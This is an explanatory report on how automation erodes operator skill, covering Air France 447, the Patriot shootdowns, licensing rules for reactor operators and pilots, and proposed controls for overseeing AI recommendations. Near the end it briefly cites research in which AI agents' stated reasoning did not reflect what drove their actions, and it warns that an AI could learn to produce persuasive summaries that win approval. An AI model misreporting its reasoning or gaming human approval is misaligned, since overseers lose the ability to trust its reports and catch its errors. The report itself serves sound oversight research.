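The BEA listed "inappropriate control inputs" among the causes of the crash, but explained them more by skills the pilots had hardly had a chance to learn than by skills they had lost. The pilots had no practice in flying by hand at high altitude. They had met stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions years earlier, at low altitude and with the warning expected. According to the BEA, training did not make up for the lack of manual flying at altitude. The crash is often cited as a case of deskilling, in which pilots forgot how to fly because the autopilot did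 it for them, but this was a failure to build a skill. Automation still contributed to both the lack of practice and the surprise.

The investigators also blamed the cockpit's displays and warnings. None of the messages on the display identified the airspeed fault. The flight director's steering bars disappeared and reappeared, at times directing the pilot to raise the nose, and the BEA thought he probably followed them. If so, he was showing automation bias during an emergency. The procedure for unreliable airspeed requires pilots to switch the flight director off so that they don't follow misleading bars. The stall warning stopped and started because the computers rejected implausibly low speed readings.

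In Casner's simulator, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose at the first stall warning, so most pilots can respond correctly. But they knew they were in an experiment, and they had not just been woken to deal with a failure over the Atlantic at night. The BEA doubted that rehearsed exercises prepare a crew for the shock of such a failure.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the system since the late 1970s and helped the Army investigate what had gone wrong. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) is his account of these events.

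Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army took the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. Patriot operated in much more crowded airspace, and its rules handled ambiguous objects poorly.

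The system classified the Tornado as a radar-homing missile. After that, commanders kept their launchers on standby so that they could check again before firing. Radio interference then caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battle ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile where it had been sent and locked on to the F-18.

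The officer had either not known which mode the batteries were in or forgotten it under pressure. He needed to know how the system would respond to his order and how far to trust what it reported, and more skill at firing missiles by hand would not have helped him. Hawley argues that this is why automation often raises the expertise a job requires. Operators have less to do from moment to moment but more to monitor. They have to understand how the machine reaches its decisions to notice when one is wrong, and in a missile attack they may have only seconds to do so.

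The crews had instead trained largely on drills with set answers, and had learned to trust the system without question. Hawley describes an automated system with an inadequately trained crew as, in effect, fully automated. The Army's board of inquiry criticised the emphasis on "rote drills" but also recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this recommendation unfair because the crews had done what they had been taught.

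Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had made matters worse. Afterwards, the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. This resembles what Gan and Gan's model predicts when a checker improves, though the Army seems to have acted out of overconfidence. No individual had to forget anything for the organisation's verification capacity to fall. (The US Army was also shrinking in those years, so confidence in the machine may not have been the only reason.)

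Hawley had warned against this use of the automatic mode in a 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral witness, and his account partly vindicates him. But the warning also makes his explanation more credible than one devised after the event. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's output, but they still made similar mistakes in later tests that departed from the script.

### Why accidents cannot give a rate

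Accident reports can show that a failure is possible. Air France 447 shows that three qualified pilots can fail to recognise a stall, and the F-18 case shows that a human check can fail even after commanders have deliberately strengthened it. To find out how often such failures happen, researchers would also need to count the times when people coped.

Those cases attract less attention. Ebbatson mentions an A330 whose flight computer pitched it sharply nose-down in 2008. The crew disconnected the autopilot and recovered by hand, and investigators praised their flying. The BEA found that crews who lost their airspeed readings on earlier flights had also tended to dismiss the stall warning as false. On those flights the warning was brief, and ignoring it did no harm as long as the aircraft kept its speed, attitude and thrust. This reaction could therefore be common but rarely fatal.

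Hawley reports that two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. That is 18%, but with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. These figures leave out any false targets that crews recognised in time.

Even a reliable count of failures would not show whether automation had caused more deaths than it prevented, because when an autopilot prevents a tired pilot's mistake, there is usually no accident to investigate. Researchers would have to compare accident rates with and without the automation, but in aviation the engines, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Hawley wants the Army to keep Patriot's automatic mode, because people could not react fast enough to a large missile attack, but to use it more selectively, with crews who have spent longer learning the job.

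### A firm that lost its expertise and one that kept experts

Office work provides a clearer example of an organisation losing a skill. Rinta-Kahila's *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?* describes an accounting company that had used software for years to do much of its fixed-asset accounting, which includes working out how the value of equipment and buildings falls over time. When the company stopped using the software, its accountants could no longer do the work, but the company realised this only after a client found errors in their reports. It had to pay the software's supplier to correct the errors, and the accountants had to relearn the task.

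The software followed fixed rules and hardly ever made mistakes, so the accountants had stopped checking its reports and lost track of what it was doing. They had also stopped keeping up with tax law, because the supplier did that for them. People can lose competence this way without forgetting anything. An accountant who remembered everything from ten years earlier would still have got some reports wrong, and a controller who has not followed changes in routes or procedures could have the same problem.

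The accounting manager still thought the software was highly beneficial, and he may have been right. His team had time to relearn the task, and the mistakes could be corrected. A high-reliability organisation may have neither advantage. More worrying for such an organisation is that the loss stayed hidden as long as the software worked, and that a customer discovered it.

Antti Salovaara, Kalle Lyytinen and Esko Penttinen studied a different arrangement in *High Reliability in Digital Organizing* (2019), at a company that protects its customers against malicious software. The company relied heavily on automated detection, but such programs depend on their designers' assumptions and cannot detect by themselves when those assumptions no longer hold. The company therefore kept human experts working alongside the automation to deal with threats the software could not handle.

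This probably preserves skill better than asking experts to approve results that are nearly always right, because the experts spend their time on hard cases. It may also be easier in computer security than elsewhere, because attackers keep inventing new methods and so provide a steady supply of cases that defeat the automation. An air traffic control centre with a good planning tool might see few such cases. One company's experience also cannot show how well its experts would do if the automated detection stopped and they had to handle the ordinary cases too.

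### How far the analogy with AI goes

In several of these cases, people knew they had lost the automation. The autopilot on Air France 447 disconnected, and the accountants' software was no longer available. An AI that recommends a bad reroute normally gives no such signal. The lagging altimeter and Patriot's false missile are better comparisons, because in both cases a machine presented wrong information as if it were right.

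The evidence that recent practice matters comes mainly from the two larger pilot studies, which measured how precisely people flew by hand. Judging a reroute or diagnosis suggested by AI is more like the navigation and fault-finding in Casner's study, which tested only 16 people. If mental skills fade faster than manual ones, operators who check AI advice may need more frequent practice than pilots need for landings, but nobody has measured how much more.

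Older automation was also easier to learn about. Patriot's crews could have been taught that a launcher in automatic mode fires as soon as it is ready, and that would have stayed true until somebody changed the design. A machine-learning system can fail on a case that looks ordinary to a person, and an update can change which cases it gets wrong. But current AI can handle many ambiguous situations that Patriot's fixed rules could not have handled, so its operators may have fewer but harder errors to catch.

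The pilots in these studies worked under rules that require recent landings and regular tests, so the results may understate how much skill people would lose in a job that doesn't require practice.

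## How licensed operators are kept in practice and checked today

Reactor operators and airline pilots lose the right to work if they have not done the job recently, and they must pass repeated tests. Regulators wrote the main US rules in 1987 for reactor operators and in 1978 for pilots, to keep them able to run a reactor or fly an aircraft. Regulators did not design the rules to test whether a person can catch a computer's bad advice, although a few of the required exercises come close to testing this.

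### Reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each reactor operator for one plant, for six years at a time. *Subpart F—Licenses*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the licence conditions. One is a recency rule, which requires a minimum amount of recent practice. To keep a licence active, an operator at a power reactor must work in the role for at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. That is 56 or 60 hours, roughly a ninth of a full-time job, so an instructor or a manager can keep a licence active alongside other work.

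The count restarts each quarter, so the rule allows long gaps. An operator who works five 12-hour shifts in the first week of January and five more in the last week of June meets the minimum in both quarters, despite more than five months between the two sets of shifts.

An operator who falls short of the quarterly minimum must work 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague, in the position he or she will fill, before returning. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all the required shift handover procedures. This is a sensible remedy for someone who has lost track of the plant's condition. It is less obviously a remedy for lost skill, because a reactor often runs steadily for long periods and the operator may have nothing to diagnose in 40 hours. The quarterly minimum has the same limitation, since both requirements count time in the role without recording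 how many faults the operator found or missed.

The second safeguard is requalification, the repeated training and testing that licensed operators must pass to keep working. Each training programme lasts no more than 24 months, and the next must follow promptly. Operators take a comprehensive written examination in each programme and an operating test every year, in which they must show they can carry out a sample of the actions the job requires.

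The standard programme also lists 27 operations and faults for operators to practise. They must practise 12 of these every year, including starting up and shutting down the reactor and responding to a loss of coolant, electrical power or water flow through the core. They must practise the other 15 every two years. Plants use simulators for whatever they cannot do on the real reactor, which includes nearly all the accidents.

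Two items on the two-year list resemble the problem of checking an AI: a malfunction of an automatic control system that affects the nuclear reaction, and a failure of the instruments that measure the reaction. In both, the operator may have to work out that a machine is wrong while the rest of the plant is behaving normally. Casner's pilots found this hard when their altimeter lagged. Two years is a long interval for a skill of this kind, though nobody has established the right one.

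The list also allows exceptions. Senior operators get credit for directing an exercise without handling the controls themselves. The NRC may also approve a different programme if the plant has developed it through a "systems approach to training", which means analysing the job, deriving learning objectives from it, and checking whether people have met them. A plant could use this freedom to have operators practise catching bad advice from software, but it could also drop important exercises.

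A pass is good evidence that an operator could handle the events the examiners chose when expecting trouble. But examiners see each operator deal with too few faults to estimate what share of a particular kind of error that person would catch in a year of ordinary shifts. The regulations also don't specify whether operators may use an AI search tool or adviser during the test. If they may, a pass no longer measures unaided performance.

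Plants have the records to make a better estimate. They must keep each operator's examination answers and operating-test results until the licence comes up for renewal, and supervisors or trainers must systematically observe how operators perform. A plant that pooled these records over several years could see which faults its crews miss most often and whether they missed more after a new tool arrived. NRC inspection guidance also calls for inspectors to observe both control-room work and requalification training each quarter, though they may defer a visit if there is little to see.

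### Airline pilots

eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* bars a pilot from serving in an airline crew unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the preceding 90 days. The 90 days are counted back from each flight, so a pilot cannot go five months without practice and stay qualified, as a reactor operator can. Landings in an approved simulator count if the crew flies the simulator as it would a normal flight and does not use the controls that reposition the aircraft for another try.

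A pilot who has not made three landings in the past 90 days must make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine and an instrument landing in the lowest visibility the airline is allowed to operate in. The check pilot must certify that the pilot is proficient, and can require further manoeuvres first. A pilot who stays current by making three uneventful landings every 90 days does not have to do any of this, though the airline's regular proficiency checks include similar manoeuvres.

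Long-haul pilots often struggle to log enough landings, because their flights involve few landings and several pilots share them. According to Flying's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international routes have always renewed their landing currency in the simulator, and many domestic pilots did the same during the pandemic.

A pilot can make more than twice the legal minimum of three landings in 90 days and still be measurably out of practice. The long-haul first officers in Haslbeck's study averaged 2.4 landings a month, or about seven in 90 days, and flew less accurately than their short-haul colleagues. They were European pilots, but the European minimum is also three in 90 days. The study does not show how many landings would have been enough.

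The rule also doesn't specify how much of the flying the pilot must do. eCFR's *§ 135.247 Pilot qualifications*, which covers smaller commuter and charter operators, requires a captain carrying passengers to have been the "sole manipulator of the flight controls" for the three takeoffs and landings. The airline rule doesn't include this wording. Airline pilots normally take off and land by hand, so the difference may matter little for takeoffs and landings. But neither rule covers the hours in between, when the autopilot is flying and the flight computer is navigating. A pilot could satisfy the recency rule for an entire career without ever navigating unaided, the task that gave Casner's pilots trouble.

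Training rules fill part of the gap. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand at low speed, through an instrument departure and arrival, and after losing reliable airspeed readings. The Air France 447 accident began with a loss of reliable airspeed readings. But these sessions are occasional and take place with an instructor, and pilots know that something is about to go wrong.

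### Encouraging manual flight without counting it

In 2013 the FAA became worried that pilots were making more errors when flying by hand. Gan and Gan recount that the agency encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both training and everyday flights, reasoning that constant use of automation does not reinforce the skill. Later that year a working group of government and industry experts also recommended giving pilots opportunities to practise.

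Three years later the Inspector General of the Department of Transportation, who audits the FAA, found that the agency had no process for making sure that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient without it. The FAA was also not well placed to determine how often pilots flew by hand, so it could not tell whether airlines had acted on its advice.

The time pilots spend flying by hand is not hard to record. Airliners' flight recorders register when the autopilot is on, and many airlines already analyse this kind of data to find unsafe trends. The difficulty is partly trust. US programmes for sharing flight data generally remove the pilots' identities, because crews would be less willing to take part if the data could be used against them. An airline can therefore learn that its pilots hand-fly an average of six minutes per flight without learning that one of them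 has not flown by hand since spring. To apply a rule about individual practice, the airline would need records for each pilot, and it would have to persuade its pilots that nobody would use those records to punish them.

Later guidance has been more detailed but is still advisory. In 2022 the FAA issued an advisory circular on managing the flight path, which recommends that airlines give pilots clear policies on manual flying and chances to practise it, though airlines may meet their obligations in other ways. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency issued its own advice on manual flying in 2013. European rules adopted in 2020 also let airlines replace some traditional checks with evidence-based training, in which instructors grade each pilot on a set of competencies. They grade controlling the aircraft's path by hand separately from controlling it through automation, so a pilot's skill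 with automation does not hide weak manual flying. These grades are a better measure of skill than a count of landings, but they come from simulator sessions rather than routine flights.

### Second checks in ordinary work

Licences and tests cover what people can do. High-reliability organisations also arrange the work so that a second person is likely to see a mistake before it does harm.

In a peer check, a colleague confirms an action before it is taken. For example, a reactor operator points at a switch and says what he or she is about to do, and the colleague confirms that the switch and the action are both right. Independent verification comes after the action. A second person might go alone to a valve and establish its position without relying on the first person's report. The peer check can stop a slip that would cause immediate harm. Independent verification takes longer, but the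 second person is less likely to be influenced by the first.

That independence greatly reduces the number of errors that both people miss. Suppose each of two people misses 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 1%. If instead half of each person's misses are errors that nobody could see from the available evidence, because a gauge is wrong or a page is missing from the manual, both will miss about 5.3%. Adding a third or fourth person would hardly help. Two operators who share one AI display can have the same problem.

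Real checks also tend to lose their independence. For *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a second nurse to check most of these doses. Only about 1% of the doses that required a check got an independent one. For more than 90%, the first nurse had already shared information with the second, such as the calculated dose. Among the doses that required a check, those that were double-checked were not significantly less likely to contain an error than those that were not.

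The comparison is imperfect because few of these doses went unchecked, and nurses may have skipped the check when the dose was simple. Still, an auditor looking at the signatures would have concluded that the policy was working. Signatures show whether a second person took part. To learn what that person adds, the hospital would have to record the second nurse's answer before that nurse hears the first nurse's, and count how often the two answers differ.

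Two-person rules forbid anyone to act alone, and some make it impossible. The best-known ones protect nuclear weapons, where the main danger is a person acting without authority. Control rooms have a milder version. While a US power reactor is operating, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed operator must be at the controls. Such a rule reliably prevents solitary action, and compliance is easy to observe. But compliance is much weaker evidence that errors of judgement will be caught, because two people can agree on a mistake, especially if one is the other's boss.

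Many organisations give every worker the authority to stop a job that looks unsafe. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on the flight deck can halt flight operations. The number of stops is hard to interpret by itself. A year without one may mean that the work was safe, that nobody noticed the danger, or that workers had seen someone punished for speaking up. Managers learn more from how a worker is treated after stopping a job by mistake. If the worker is thanked, others will probably keep raising alarms they are unsure about, which are the ones that matter when a normally reliable system is wrong.

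Near-miss reporting collects errors that someone noticed. NASA has run a confidential reporting system for US aviation since 1976, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The reports are good for revealing types of error, often before they kill anyone. But they cannot show what share of errors people catch, because nobody reports an error they didn't notice. If a control centre collected reports of bad AI reroutes and its controllers became less able to recognise them, the number of reports would fall and the AI would appear to be improving.

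### Planted images at airport checkpoints

Airport security avoids this problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener decides whether to stop the bag, and then a message reveals that the threat was a test. Each picture is a seeded error, a known error planted among checked cases to test whether people detect it. Because the airport knows how many it planted, it can calculate every screener's hit rate from unannounced tests during ordinary work, a figure that none of the licensing rules above produces.

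Estimating one screener's hit rate precisely takes a lot of data. A screener who finds 80 of 100 planted images could plausibly have a true hit rate anywhere from about 71% to 87%. At five images a shift, collecting those 100 results would take 20 shifts, and detecting a five-point decline in one person would take far longer. Results for a whole team accumulate quickly.

Planting threats may also improve screeners' checking. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images somewhat like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues later found a similar tendency in newly trained airport screeners. Real bombs are far rarer than one in a hundred bags, so screeners at a checkpoint without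 planted images work in close to the worst conditions for finding one.

Further experiments by the same group suggested that rarity mostly makes people less willing to report a target, and has much less effect on their skill, as measured by d′. Short bursts of frequent targets with immediate feedback helped to restore their willingness. If planted images work in the same way, screeners who see them will catch more threats and also stop more innocent bags. That is worthwhile at a checkpoint, where a needless search takes a few minutes. But an organisation could mistake this extra caution for skill unless it also counted false alarms. The airport can't get that count from the planted images alone, so it also has to record the bags that screeners stopped and found harmless.

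There is little evidence that the method helps staff find more real threats, mainly because real threats are so rare that no airport could measure the difference. Undercover tests are the nearest substitute. In 2015, years after US airports had begun projecting false images, ABC News reported that testers had carried mock weapons and explosives past US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. But the testers were trying to defeat the whole checkpoint, including the body scanners and hand searches, so the result doesn't show how well staff read X-rays.

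A high score on planted images applies only to threats like those in the library, seen on a screen. Screeners can come to recognise the stored pictures, and an attacker may bring something the library lacks. The method also ends when the screener presses the button, so checking whether the person who opens the bag finds the weapon requires a separate test.

### What the NRC is changing

In February 2026 the NRC's *The Future of Operator Licensing* (2026) announced a revision of Part 55, the nuclear regulations that contain the shift minimum and the annual test. It also reported that the NRC had already changed the grading of mistakes in the operating test to better reflect their importance for safety, which should make a pass more meaningful. A plant comparing its crews' results over the years will have to allow for this change.

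The proposed revision appeared on 24 September as part of a much larger package, and the public had until 9 November to comment, according to the NRC's *Documents for Comment*. The package carries out a presidential order to modernise nuclear regulation and would apply to both existing and new plants. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists "flexibility for licensing reactor control-room staff" among the package's effects, along with less routine reporting and record-keeping. This flexibility could let plants replace hours of uneventful attendance with more demanding exercises, or it could let them do less. The existing minimum applies until the NRC adopts a final rule.

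The NRC is also updating its guidance on training simulators. Its *Draft Regulatory Guide* (2026), published in April, would endorse a 2018 industry standard for the simulators that plants use in operating tests and requalification. The September package included another draft of it. The guide is meant to ensure that a simulator covers enough of the plant, and behaves enough like it, for the results to count. Plants generally would not have to follow it. Any test of unaided skill needs a faithful simulator, but the test covers only what trainers put into the simulator. If a plant installs an AI adviser in the control room, its trainers will have to decide whether the simulated adviser should sometimes be wrong.

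A more radical change is already law in Part 53, a new set of regulations for advanced reactors that the NRC published on 30 March 2026. It separates interaction-dependent plants, where people may have to act to keep an accident under control, from self-reliant plants, where they don't have to. eCFR's *§ 53.740 Facility licensee requirements* applies a different set of operator rules to each class.

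| | Existing plants (Part 55) | New plants that depend on operators (Part 53) | New self-reliant plants (Part 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | The NRC licenses each operator | The NRC licenses each operator | A general licence covers anyone employed at the controls |
| Recent work | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Whatever the plant's NRC-approved proficiency programme requires | Whatever the plant's proficiency programme requires |
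| Repeat tests | Operating test every year, written examination every two years | Examination at least every 24 months | Examination at an interval set in the plant's NRC-approved programme |
| After a failed test | The NRC may require more training before the operator returns | Off duty until retrained and passed | Off duty until retrained and passed |

Part 53 relaxes operator licensing where safety does not depend on the operator. Under eCFR's *§ 53.810 Generally licensed reactor operators*, people at a self-reliant plant do not need an individual licence from the NRC. They hold a general licence through their job and lose it when they leave, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 53.820* (2026). eCFR's *§ 53.815 Generally licensed reactor operator training, examination, and proficiency programs* still requires the plant to train them, have them work the controls of the reactor or a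 simulator, test them at the start and repeatedly afterwards, and let an NRC representative attend.

eCFR's *§ 53.800 Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities* sets five criteria that a plant must meet to qualify as self-reliant. Most of them require showing that the plant can meet its safety limits in the analysed accidents without human action. A stricter one requires the safety features to be immune to credible human mistakes, so that an operator cannot disable or defeat them, whether by doing the wrong thing or by failing to act.

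This turns Bainbridge's advice about automatic shutdown into law. If the analysis is right, an operator who has forgotten everything can cost the company money but cannot cause a serious release of radiation. The remaining danger is an accident that the analysts did not think of, and Perrow would have expected one sooner or later. Neither the examinations nor the proficiency programme can measure operators' readiness for such an accident, since the plant will base both on the same understanding of how the reactor can fail.

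The rules for plants that do depend on their operators may matter more. eCFR's *§ 53.780 Training, examination, and proficiency program* drops the fixed number of shifts and has each plant propose how its operators will stay proficient and regain proficiency after a lapse. That makes sense for a reactor whose operators seldom touch the controls, because 56 hours of watching a screen may preserve very little skill. It also makes plants harder to compare. Anyone can check whether an operator has met a fixed minimum, but the quality of a tailored programme depends on the evidence the plant offers and the NRC's willingness to question it.

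Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), two NRC specialists, write in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation* that operators of advanced reactors may perform few manual actions in routine work and mostly monitor, diagnose and handle exceptions. In some designs, operators in one control room would run several reactors, perhaps at distant sites, which adds the risk of acting on the wrong one. Morrow and Hughes Green expect long periods of low engagement with sudden peaks of demand, a pattern already familiar at existing plants. They consider regular training, realistic simulation and scenario practice essential for keeping rarely used skills.

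Applicants for a licence also run crews through realistic normal and abnormal scenarios to show that people can operate the new design. These trials can expose a confusing display or an impossible workload before the plant opens. However, the crews have usually just finished their training. Only testing them again can show how well they perform after five years of watching the automation succeed.

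## Proposed rules for checking each AI recommendation

Licences and repeat tests do not cover what an operator should do when an AI recommendation appears on the screen. Three works from 2026 propose rules for this. Stein's paper for the July conference on Probabilistic Safety Assessment and Management (PSAM) is about staff who review nuclear safety documents with AI help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, lists aids for people who supervise AI agents. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, by Gaube, Langer and colleagues, offers a template for describing who oversees an AI and how, and fills it in for air traffic control and three other fields.

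All three argue from earlier research, and none tested its rules together. Filling in the template did show, on paper, that two overseers of a hiring process might each leave the oversight to the other. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most research on human oversight as either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. The evidence for each rule therefore comes mainly from experiments on something similar to it.

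Stein's five controls cover most of what the others propose.

| Control | What the organisation would do | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verification | Have a qualified reviewer assess safety-significant findings before seeing the AI's answer | Reviewers starting from the AI's answer |
| Uncertainty and limits | Display the AI's confidence, assumptions and known weaknesses prominently | False precision |
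| Traceability | Link every finding to the requirement, document or fact behind it | Findings that nobody can audit |
| Manual exercises | Do selected reviews without AI on a fixed schedule | Loss of skill |
| Accountability and monitoring | Name the person responsible for each judgement and track how people use the advice | Everyone assuming that someone else has checked |

The manual exercises work over months, while the other controls affect how people handle individual recommendations.

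### Evidence that does not come from the AI

Under a grounding requirement, an organisation must link each AI recommendation to evidence the operator can inspect without relying on the AI. If an air traffic planning tool predicts that a sector will be overloaded at 15:40, the operator should be able to open the flight plans and weather observations in the systems that hold them. The evidence might be a laboratory result in a hospital or an instrument reading in a reactor control room.

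"Grounding requirement" does not appear to be a formal term in any nuclear, aviation or medical standard, but the idea exists under other names. Stein calls it traceability. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that help run computer networks, uses the terms "tool grounding" and "evidence traces" (records of what an agent looked up before it proposed an action). US law comes close to making the idea a rule. Since 2016, it has exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. Software that fails this condition can still reach the market as a regulated device. The exemption also excludes software that analyses medical images, such as the tools for mammograms and colonoscopies.

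An explanation is different because it is more output from the same AI. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) borrows a distinction from research on older automation between "seeing-into" transparency, which tries to show how a system works inside, and "seeing-through" transparency, which gives the reasons for a conclusion. Bye does not expect the first from AI but thinks the second may be achievable. But an AI can give plausible reasons for a wrong conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents' stated reasoning did not reflect what had driven their actions, and propose comparing an agent's summary of its work with the raw log.

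Stein describes a 2023 experiment in which clinicians from 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could be due to chance.

This is a reason to doubt explanations, but there is less direct evidence that grounding works better. In the Google DeepMind experiments, search results and quotations made no significant difference once participants had more practice. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which people took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Links could therefore make a wrong answer more persuasive to an operator who never opens them.

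A link also leads only to evidence the AI selected. A search tool can overlook the relevant procedure even if every link it provides is correct. Operators therefore need a way to search the records without the AI, and enough knowledge to suspect that something is missing.

### Judging before seeing the answer

In an independent-first check, which Mitchell and colleagues call pre-commitment, the operator records a judgement before seeing the AI's. Experiments on cognitive forcing give this check some support.

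According to Stein, clinicians in several controlled studies changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6% to 11% of cases after consulting an automated aid. An independent-first check would not necessarily prevent these changes, but it would record them. An organisation could then require anyone who changes their answer to name the evidence, other than the AI's recommendation, that persuaded them.

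Once the organisation learns the right answers, it could also use the operators' first answers to calculate how often they were right on their own, without switching the AI off for a day. The figure might be too low, because operators who know that the AI's answer is coming may put little effort into theirs.

Stein would require an independent judgement only for safety-significant findings, because of the time it takes. If each judgement takes five minutes, 1,000 of them take 83 hours, whereas the 50 most important take just over four. Someone then has to decide which 50 matter most, and if the AI decides, it may class a dangerous recommendation as routine.

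Findings that nothing is wrong need particular care. Stein distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. If an AI wrongly reports that a reactor design meets every requirement, operators have no warning to investigate, and the mistake could be serious. An independent-first rule should therefore cover important "no problem found" results and a random sample of the cases that the AI treats as routine.

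Mitchell and colleagues also suggest letting people choose whether and when to see the AI's output. This would give operators who want practice a chance to work unaided. It may not help other operators much, because people tend to dislike the designs that help most.

### Showing limits and asking for reasons

Stein wants an AI's assumptions and limits to be prominent enough to affect how people review its conclusion. A component that passes a safety limit by 1%, and only if a disputed assumption holds, should look different on the screen from one that passes by 40%. A stricter rule would put the AI's limits first, so that the operator reads "not tested with failed sensors" before the recommendation. Stein does not ask for this order, and it seems to be untested.

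The nearest evidence is mixed. The traffic-light ratings improved physicians' diagnoses, but DeepMind's fuller display, which included the AI's confidence, made people less accurate. A confidence figure is also useful only if it matches actual accuracy, so that answers marked 90% are correct about nine times in ten. Bye notes that AI engineers may be satisfied with 94% correct answers, whereas nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. Establishing such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three million cases without a failure, so no control room could confirm it from its own experience.

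Another proposal is to ask operators for a reason both when they accept advice and when they reject it. Hospital software often asks doctors why they are overriding a drug alert, but not why they are following one, which makes agreement the easier choice. Mitchell and colleagues propose questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" Stein wants reviewers to record their doubts and the alternatives they considered. Varone, Bolici and Crowston (2026) expect routine steps like these to help people keep their skills as well as catch errors. Their paper, *From Learning-by-Doing to Doing-Without-Learning*, is conceptual and supported so far by 16 preliminary interviews about programming with AI.

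A useful reason refers to something another person can check, such as "the other two gauges are steady", whereas "the recommendation appears sound" adds nothing to the approval. Experiments that Stein cites found that people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both commission and omission, but that merely having to follow a procedure did not have the same effect. A box for reasons may therefore achieve little if operators treat it as paperwork. Extra signatures may not help much either, since teams in these experiments were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag.

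Stein concludes that whoever approves a finding should be clearly responsible for its correctness. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers or organisations. Holding someone responsible is fair only if they had the time and evidence to judge the recommendation and the authority to refuse it.

### Keeping approvals, changes and overrides apart

In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, a controller can accept, change or override a recommendation. The controller can also ask a pilot, supervisor or ground worker to verify it, switch off the AI function and work manually, or refer the problem to technical support. A log that records only approvals and rejections doesn't show these other responses. A controller who accepts a reroute but changes the altitude has probably found something wrong with it. If the log counts this as an approval, it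 makes the AI look more reliable than it is and the controller look less careful.

Even a detailed log can be hard to interpret. Suppose the share of recommendations that controllers accept unchanged rises from 90% to 98% in a year. The AI may have improved, or the controllers may have stopped looking. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether controllers spend less time on each review while approving as many as before, whether they still take longer over complicated cases, and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. Changes in these patterns can justify a closer look, but controllers may just have become faster with experience. Testing them with seeded errors would give a clearer answer.

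Developers may want to use the log to improve the AI. Gaube and colleagues describe developers analysing accepted and rejected recommendations to find faults and retrain models. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if tired people approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, and training treats each approval as a success, the AI may learn to produce more such summaries. They present this feedback loop as plausible, not as something observed in a control room. A sensible precaution is to check separately whether a sample of the approvals was right before training on them.

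### One recommendation in a reactor control room

Bye discusses AI that would filter alarms or help diagnose faults in nuclear control rooms. The invented case below follows one recommendation from such an AI through the whole procedure. In a pressurised-water reactor, heat from the core boils water in large vessels called steam generators, and the steam drives the turbine. An alarm signals low water in one steam generator. The AI adviser diagnoses a falling level and recommends pumping in more water.

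The display shows the alarm but not yet the recommendation. The operator sees that one level gauge is falling while two others on the same vessel are steady, and that water is flowing in as fast as steam is flowing out. The operator records a first judgement that the gauge is probably faulty and the flow should stay as it is.

The display then lists the adviser's limits. The adviser used only the falling gauge, and nobody has tested it with a failed gauge. The recommendation appears below this, with a link to the gauge's readings in the plant's own instrument system. The operator opens the link and sees that the reading dropped instantly, faster than the vessel could lose water with the flows in balance.

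Before deciding, the operator asks a colleague who has not seen the recommendation to read the two flows. The colleague reports that they match. The operator overrides the advice and enters a reason on the form: "Other gauges steady, flows equal." The operator would also have had to enter a reason for agreeing with the adviser.

The log records the first judgement, the recommendation, the override, the reason and the time taken. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this real-time oversight from two slower layers. In the systemic layer, engineers look for patterns across many cases. In this example, they search the log for other recommendations based on a single gauge, and they switch off the level advice until the developer has corrected it. In the compliance layer, safety officers confirm that the engineers have done this and that the plant has met its regulatory duties.

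The procedure depends on the operator knowing that equal flows should keep the level steady. An operator who had lost that knowledge might have recorded "level falling, add water" and then taken the AI's matching recommendation as confirmation.

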